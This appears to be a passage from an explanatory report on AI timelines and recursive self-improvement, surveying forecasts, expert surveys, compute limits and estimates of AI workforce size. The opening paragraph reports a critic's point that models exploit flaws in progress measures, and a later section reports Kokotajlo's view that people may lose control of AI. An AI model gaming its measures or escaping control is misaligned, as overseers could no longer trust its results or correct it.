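Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also argues that skill will carry over. One critic told him that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work, because models exploit any flaw in a measure. He answered that AI research has measures of general ability, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Advances on narrow tests have also spread before. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many fields.

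Patel also worked with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, to compare training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic examples, and AI researchers can do that work without knowing law or medicine. This only partly answers Reed, because the study covered the text that models learn from first, not the practice he thinks they lack.

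### Learning on the job

A new employee gets feedback on mistakes and is much more useful six months later. Today's models mostly don't improve like this. After training, a model's knowledge is fixed, and it loses whatever it picks up during a task unless someone saves notes for it to read next time. AI researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) called the lack of continual learning in AI models "a huge bottleneck". According to *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he thought large companies were failing to use AI because it was hard to get normal human-like work out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy.

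Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found support for this in AI companies' spending. They were paying suppliers to build environments that taught models to use a web browser or to write financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would have little point if the companies were close to a model that learned like a person, because it could pick up such skills at work. Reed describes the same practice at one supplier, Mechanize, where an engineer spends a week fixing a single weakness.

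Patel has since changed his forecast, but he still considers current models worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He now expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would produce systems as generally capable as people. Kokotajlo answered Erdil similarly, saying that weaknesses such as needing too much data would disappear as research sped up.

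Forethought suggests three ways that might happen. Models already learn far more efficiently from material they see during a task than from training, and researchers could extend that ability, generate practice data from a few real examples, or search for new methods. Forethought isn't sure that training itself will ever be as efficient as human learning, but it expects some combination of these approaches to work.

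However, poor learning might slow the research meant to fix it. Models can work with today's AI methods because they trained on millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs about them. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists, so the AI may be worse than a human researcher at using it. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". It thinks data problems are unlikely to more than double the length of a software explosion, but might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

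Some researchers expect fast but more limited progress. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI across many chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. If continual learning depends on a new idea, better engineering may help researchers test that idea but not come up with it.

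Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a cycle that he thought might repeat more times than people expect. A new model amazes people, some decide it is AGI, and after a month or so it starts to feel dumb. The next model fixes some of the weaknesses, but the rest hold it back. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, gave poor generalisation and a failure to solve continual learning as his default explanation, but he thought that outcome unlikely.

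The argument from learning supports a wide range of dates better than it supports a late one. Solving continual learning could take one year or twenty, and current models give little indication of which is more likely.

### Computing power and the feedback loop

If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the computing power for experiments, most of them will spend their time waiting to run experiments. Companies can buy more chips, but chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build.

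The formula that Growiec and colleagues use for human and machine thinking can also show how tight this limit might be. Suppose computing power stays fixed while research labour grows, and the two start out equally important. As before, ω measures how easily one can replace the other. If ω is below zero, progress can never be faster than (1/2)^(1/ω) times today's pace, however much labour AI adds.

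| ω | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2x | 32x | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.5 | 2.3x | 3.8x | 4x |
| −1 | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that if ω is −0.2, progress could speed up to at most about 30 times today's pace. That limit would not rule out an explosion, since a decade of progress would then take four months. If ω is −1, however, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the pace.

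Evidence from AI companies can't yet show which row is right. Cotra estimated a speed-up of about 10x in research labour at Anthropic, and at that level a world with no ceiling looks much like one with a ceiling of 32x. The difference would be clear only after AI had added far more labour.

Forethought is more worried about a different version of the compute argument. Some improvements to algorithms work better in models trained with more computing power and data. If algorithms would improve half as fast without growth in training compute, the feedback loop would be half as strong, and Forethought thinks this could very plausibly block a software explosion.

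In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On that estimate, each gain in AI now produces a further gain only a tenth to a fifth as large. At a fifth, an initial gain of 1 would grow to a total of 1.25 (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ...) and then stop unless companies added more people or chips. Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

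Naam published this in September, and part of his case was that he saw no runaway acceleration. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which weakens that part. If AI caused the doubling, the feedback loop is probably stronger than Naam thought, though a single doubling isn't runaway acceleration.

### Erdil's forecast

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about this loop, which Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In his scenario, computing power stays fixed and real-world data roughly fixed, but better AI uses both so much more efficiently that something like ten years of progress happens in six months. In the debate, Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks progress would probably accelerate a lot once AI had taken over the whole research process.

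Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities aren't hugely different, and that either one means the world needs a workable plan. They also agreed that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially.

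Erdil now expects full automation somewhat sooner than he did in 2025. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that year, he expected AI to be able to automate literally everything people can do remotely by about 2045. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as his median for economic growth above 5% a year in the United States. His reasons included slow progress in common sense, routine physical tasks and AI's ability to act as an agent. He also conceded, in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, that some of his predictions from 2023 had been too conservative, particularly about mathematics.

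Erdil's median for full automation is now about 14 years away. That is still much later than Kokotajlo's forecast, but "decades" better describes what Erdil used to expect. He has moved his date about five years earlier in under two years, and he may have to move it again. He accepts that AI is progressing faster than he predicted, but he has kept his doubts about the feedback loop, which don't depend on his forecasting record.

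### Slow adoption

Even a very capable AI has no effect on a job until someone uses it there. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. It may transform society, but only as people find uses for it and reorganise their work around it.

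Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, test the idea on the profession that has adopted AI fastest. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI has mostly taken over the building. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

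If developers spend a quarter of their time writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the whole job takes 78% of the time it used to, and output rises by 28%. If writing code took no time at all, output would still rise by only a third. The result depends on the share of time developers spend writing code, which Narayanan and Kapoor say ranges from 9% to 61% in different studies. At 61%, instant coding would more than double output.

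They don't expect better models to remove the other two parts. Once a company can hand a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so people move on to harder decisions that still give them an advantage. Society can also choose, through law and norms, to keep people accountable for what they deliver. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan extended this argument to most cognitive jobs. He expects AI to do anything that people can specify as a task, and people to do the essential, hard-to-define work between tasks.

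A good reply is that much of today's slow adoption may be due to AI's lack of capability. If companies hesitate because AI can't learn how they work, as Patel argued in 2025, they might adopt it quickly once it can. AI could also take over work without existing companies reorganising. Reed suggests that AI companies might enter one industry after another and run the businesses themselves.

Narayanan (2026) also limits the claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying the framework holds unless and until there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But someone could accept everything he says about software companies in 2026 and still expect superintelligence in 2028, because AI companies can adopt their own systems for research without waiting for anyone else.

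If Reed is right, slow adoption also delays capability. Models would need practice in hospitals, law firms and factories to get good at those jobs, so if hospitals took ten years to adopt them, their medical skill would be delayed too. Forethought thinks the general ability to learn comes first, so adoption would mainly affect how soon AI learned the details of each job.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

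The most useful evidence would come from long, poorly specified work outside software, such as preparing a complicated lawsuit or running a clinic for several months. The people who depend on the results should judge the work, since automatic graders are too lenient even about code. How models improve would also be evidence. It would support the fast view if a model trained mainly on coding and AI research also got better at running a clinic, and Reed's view if models improved in each field only after companies bought data or built practice environments for it.

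Learning on the job is easier to test. A company could keep a model in the same role for three months, correct it as a manager would a new employee, and measure whether it needed fewer corrections by the end. If the improvement lasted and carried over to related work, one of the main arguments for a timeline of decades would be much weaker.

Erdil's predictions for 2027 are partly about these weaknesses. Patel reports that Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and to control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Success at either would therefore not be evidence against Erdil's view. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so a year of steady but unspectacular progress would count against his forecast more than Erdil's.

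Evidence about the feedback loop would come from inside AI companies. The compute argument would look weak if research kept accelerating while the computing power for experiments grew no faster than before, and strong if the pace of research levelled off as companies added more AI researchers. For adoption in software, the number of useful releases is a better measure than the amount of code.

Poor AI performance outside software in 2027 would do little by itself to show which view is right, because the fast view allows for it. Forethought expects AI to improve very rapidly at AI research during a software explosion, but says it may improve much more slowly at other work. The two views differ most about what would happen after the explosion. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year, while Reed expects companies would still be collecting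 data one field at a time.

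## What surveys of forecasters say, and how past forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will do most cognitive work by 2030 or 2050. Researchers have asked thousands of people when they expect this to happen, and some of those people also made shorter-term forecasts that can now be checked. Those forecasts mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests, while several famous predictions about jobs gave dates that were much too early.

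### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals to take the 2023 survey, told them only that it was about "the future of AI progress", and offered payment. About 15% took part, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Each person saw a random subset of the questions, so 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for full automation of labour (FAOL).

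| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The team calculated these dates from three pairs of a year and a probability given by each respondent. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%, so the typical researcher did not necessarily give these dates. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

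Averaging can also make the date shift a lot when people disagree strongly. Suppose 49% of researchers were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2035, and 51% were certain that it wouldn't arrive before 2100. The average would stay at 49% for 65 years, and the 50% date would fall after 2100. If two in every hundred researchers switched to the earlier date, the 50% date would fall in 2035 or earlier. Real opinions are less extreme, but they vary widely. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between the first two surveys, then 48 years earlier in the next.

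The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But researchers now expected 15 of 18 narrower milestones that AI Impacts had asked about since 2016 to come later than they had predicted in 2016. They had also moved their forecasts for the automation of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople later, and their forecast for the automation of AI researchers earlier.

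The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Its paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Why tasks and jobs came out 69 years apart

In all three surveys in the table, researchers predicted that full automation of labor (FAOL) would come more than 60 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asked whether they really expected AI that could do everything better than people to exist for several generations without automating all jobs, including two generations in which AI did the AI research.

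The 2023 respondents' forecast that machines won't be able to do every job until 2116 is hard to believe because it conflicts with their other answers. Their median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within 30 years of HLMI. If HLMI arrived in 2047, that would probably happen by 2077.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* leaves the cause of the gap open but suggests that it may be mostly a framing effect. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, people gave dates for when four particular jobs would become automatable, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last and gave a date for that too. People who have just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a late date for "all occupations", whereas those who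 read "every task" without that exercise may picture an ordinary office job.

Wording also made a large difference within the HLMI question. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half estimated the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first method produced a 50% date of 2040, 17 years away, and the second produced 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

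Another problem with the FAOL date of 2116 is that people who answered about fixed years were not asked about any year that late. Their last year was usually around 2073, so the date depends on how the fitted curve continues over the following four decades.

A third estimate from the same survey is closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Researchers estimated how much of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area had made since they started working in it. At the same speed, the median area would need another 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The 2023 medians are therefore decent evidence that AI researchers thought human-level AI was possible within a few decades. They don't establish whether researchers meant the 2040s or the 2050s, and the FAOL date of 2116 deserves little weight.

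### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, alongside superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them in what year most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

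These dates assume that the panel reaches this agreement before 2100, which the median member of each group gave an 80% chance. If one person had given the median expert answers, their overall forecast would be a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in about 2057. Quoting 2050 as the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance ignores the condition and moves the forecast about seven years earlier.

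The experts' shorter-term forecasts suggest that they didn't derive their long-term ones from a steady trend. They also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a 2.3-fold rise in about eight months. But the experts' median date for 8 hours, another 2.4-fold rise, was 2030, while superforecasters gave 2028. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, but it seems more likely that people answered the first question by looking at a graph and the second by judging what felt plausible.

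Progress was faster than even the short forecast. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

Panel members also rated AI's historical importance. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 it would be a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank even higher, with the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. The figures are different kinds of average, which might explain the difference. But many experts could also reasonably expect AI to transform society before it outperforms top professionals in every office job.

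Among panelists who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts raised the level of AI impact they expected by 0.20 points on the ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39.

### Who answers

People who work at AI companies expect far more of AI than the public does. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its staff and to the US public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of what they now do at work, compared with 5% of US workers. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults took part. It also reports that, on average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work, while employed adults expected 28%.

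This comparison exaggerates how much the two groups disagree about AI. Many Anthropic employees write software, while American workers include nurses, cooks and drivers, so their answers would differ even if everyone had the same view of the technology. A question about AI in general is a fairer test, but even there 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff also reported bigger gains from the AI they already used. Among people who used it at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut suitable tasks to a quarter of the time or less.

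People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong among staff and the public. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how capable AI will be and how much time it will save.

Anthropic's staff may be right because they use the newest models and see research before anyone else. They also chose to work at a company whose founders expect powerful AI soon, and many would profit if it arrived. The survey can't separate these influences. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a milder version of the same split in interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, although both groups thought self-improving AI was possible.

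Generalist forecasters tend to think a sudden acceleration in AI progress is less likely than AI specialists do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%.

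That event would require progress at three times the earlier pace. Epoch AI measured a 90% acceleration in 2024, and METR estimates a further 1.4x across all developers since October 2025. Multiplying the two gives about 2.7x. The estimates may not combine this simply, and the pace would have to last for two years, but 8% now looks low.

The AI Impacts surveys have a different selection problem, since 85% of the people invited did not take part. One reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI might have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. It also found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner,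 so their lower response rate would have made the combined date slightly too late.

That is a good defence against the charge that worried researchers drove the results. But the researchers who publish at these conferences are experts in building AI, and few have any record as forecasters. Writing a good paper on image compression, for example, doesn't require any special insight into when machines will replace accountants.

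### Forecasts that have come due

Benjamin Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and later scored his own forecasts and other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months".

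AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) surveyed 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. While the survey was running, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that usually take experts hours or days. That score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*.

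Respondents to the same survey were too optimistic about software. They expected a score of 88% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
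| METR's 80% time horizon | Forecasting Research Institute experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI Impacts respondents, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | AI Digest respondents: 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |

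Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical panel member missed by more. The largest error was about mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve such a problem. A year later the estimate had barely changed. Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

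These misses are not fully independent, because a single wrong guess about the trend would have made forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons too low together. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. He often forecast something halfway between the two, and progress stayed on the faster one. Todd also admits to misreading how scores grow. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, but on the curve that AI progress has followed, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

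Bold public predictions look much worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five predictions by September 2026. It found that AI did win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as predicted, but the other four predictions failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

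Five predictions are a small sample, and the site picks the loudest ones. It also counts a prediction as missed whether it was a few months late or completely wrong. Still, the successful forecast was about a competition with a fixed set of questions, while three of the four failures were about work that people do for a living and the fourth, Musk's, was about intelligence in general.

### Grading *AI 2027*

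*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to forecast the whole process. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 with many predictions specific enough to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast, a rate at which one year of the scenario takes about 18 months.

Some of the scenario's predictions were clearly wrong. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

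Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group published. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error. The lower figure is a fairer measure of the group's public forecast, because it uses the curve that readers saw in 2025.

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories before averaging, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, which made their own scenario look worse.

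By July they had revised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites 70% to 90% from the group's August update. He ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he examined. That is fair praise for a prediction that many people considered absurd, but so far it applies only to the easier part. *AI 2027* is named for the year of the harder part, when AI takes over coding and then research.

The weakest area in February was the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed this mainly to having lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, when the scenario began. By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, the group put the factor five months ahead of the scenario. This shift from behind schedule to ahead of it within nine months may mean that the factor is growing very quickly, or that people don't yet know how to measure it.

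### From test scores to work

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. Superforecasters were right about the economy, although they were badly wrong about mathematics. Someone who switched in 2025 from trusting them to trusting the heads of AI companies would have had better forecasts of test results but worse ones about jobs.

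The economic forecast was also easy to get right. Todd thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and still wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". People who expected AGI in 2060 would have predicted the same, so a calm economy in 2026 is very little evidence of who is right about 2030.

Forecasters who have predicted benchmark scores well deserve some trust, but mainly about how fast AI will improve at tasks that someone can write down and grade. A forecast about work also requires knowing how much of each job consists of such tasks, and predicting a FrontierMath score doesn't demonstrate that knowledge. Revenue, which exceeded the forecasts, is more relevant to work because customers pay for what they find useful. But $100 billion a year in revenue is less than 1% of what American employers alone pay in wages and salaries,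 so AI companies could beat every revenue forecast for some time without a visible effect on total employment.

Tests built from real jobs have shown steadier progress than the mathematics benchmarks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's results from experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was spread across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few.

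If that trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. This forecasts work much more directly than anything based on olympiad problems, and it suggests that the public's expectations for 2030 may be too low. But it covers only separate written tasks done at "minimally sufficient quality", and most clients expect better than that. Even at that standard, if a job involves twenty such tasks a day and AI succeeds at 95% of them, the person doing the job would have to find and fix about one bad result every day.

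The panel's members mostly expected AI to be assisting with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, according to Todd. Their forecast was again too low, though by far less than in mathematics. The figure counts tasks in which a person was still involved.

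## How fast and how numerous AI workers could be

An AI system no better than a good professional could still work faster than one, either by thinking faster or by running as thousands of copies at once. Today's systems get most of their advantage from running many copies. Faster thinking saves time even when each step of reasoning depends on the last, but copies help only when the work can be divided. Ten translators can translate ten books in the time one translator needs for one book, but they can't translate a single sentence ten times faster.

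### Speed

Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word each. In September 2026, the page *Claude Fable 5.1* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, listed that model at 62 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a paid service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on special chips at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the model's standard speed.

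People speak at about 150 words a minute, according to the newsletter essay *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, and a steady typist manages perhaps 40. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* instead uses a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, because it argues that people think much more than they say or write.

| Model | Words a minute | Compared with speech | Compared with thinking |
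|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 2,400 | 16x | 6x |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,800 | 19x | 7x |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 33,750 | 225x | 89x |

Even the last column is a poor guide to how quickly work gets done. Chess players and engineers do much of their thinking without words, and models often need far more words than people do. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. Fable 5.1 would take between 27 minutes and four and a half hours to produce that many, so a model that writes 19 times as fast as people talk might finish no sooner than a person. In translation, by contrast, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

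Models also differ in how many tokens they use to reach similar results. On Artificial Analysis's (2026) index of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 while using the fewest tokens of any agent tested.

Time per finished task is a better measure of speed than tokens per second, because a model can get much faster at its work without producing tokens any faster. In simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task for the new model, which also scored higher, and about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

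### Copies

Training a leading model commonly takes tens of thousands of chips, but each running instance needs only a few dozen, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. When training ends, a company can use the same chips to run many copies of the model at once. Estimates of how many depend on several assumptions, some of them guesses.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations | Anthropic's upper figure for most Claude models of 2026 |
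| Length of training | 100 days | A typical length for leading models |
| Chips' working rate when running the model | A quarter of the rate in training | A rough allowance, since running a model uses chips less efficiently |
| Parameters used for each token | 450 billion | An outsider's guess for Claude Opus 4 models |
| Operations for each token | 900 billion | Two for each parameter used |
| Speed of each copy | 60 tokens a second | About the speed of Fable 5.1 |
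| Reading documents and instructions | Free | A simplification that makes the count too high |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The training length and the method come from *Counting AGIs*, which estimates how many human-level AI systems could run at first. Anthropic doesn't publish how many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, its models have, so the count is a guess by Vladimir Nesov in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

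The calculation then has three steps:

10^26 operations ÷ 8.64 million seconds ÷ 4 ≈ 2.9 × 10^18 operations a second

2.9 × 10^18 ÷ (9 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 million tokens a second

3.2 million ÷ 60 ≈ 54,000 copies

The number of copies depends heavily on the number of parameters. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek's flagship model, and a model that small would allow about nine times as many copies. But it would probably take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the chips used to train it would run fewer copies than that.

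Converting the number of copies into an equivalent number of human workers adds more uncertainty. The 54,000 copies would produce about 280 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that a person's thinking in an eight-hour day amounts to about 240,000 tokens, so the copies would equal 1.2 million workers. But if a day of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, as GPT-5's software tasks suggest, they would equal only 35,000 to 350,000. These estimates cover only work that the model can do.

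A company also has more chips than it used for one training run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity in autumn 2025 at about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, roughly 40% of global AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model. The low figure is for agents that read 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, and the high one is for short requests. Reading therefore takes substantial computing power, and the figure of 54,000 copies might be several times too high for agents that work through long documents.

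At the low figure, those chips could do the work of 5 million to 54 million people. That roughly agrees with *Compute as People*, a sceptical newsletter post that calculates that the world's chips could replace only about 1% of knowledge workers, even if models could do every white-collar task. But Epoch AI finds that capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. At that rate, the share of knowledge workers that chips could replace would rise from 1% to 100% in under four years. A shortage of chips could delay the replacement of office workers by a few years, but on these figures probably not by decades.

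The Millennium Prize proof of September 2026 shows what large numbers of AI agents can do. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at once, which used some 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, each produced about 41 tokens a second, which is an ordinary speed. In an interview with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, Patel (2026) compared the total to one person thinking full time for 4,000 years. Epoch AI's figure for human thinking gives about 2,200 years, and GPT-5's rates on software tasks give between 65 and 650 years.

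Brown explained that a model usually does better the longer it thinks, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so OpenAI divides the thinking among many agents. This is less efficient than using one agent because no single agent has all the others' findings. He said there wasn't yet good science on how much efficiency is lost with so many agents. OpenAI's staff also helped by moving agents from other problems and passing the best ideas between groups.

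### A century in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected that the computing power used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed estimate on how fast models read and write, so that estimate has the weakness described above. He based the number of copies on the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. That number looks high for the computing power used to train a model with 10^26 operations, but not for all the computing power a leading company owns.

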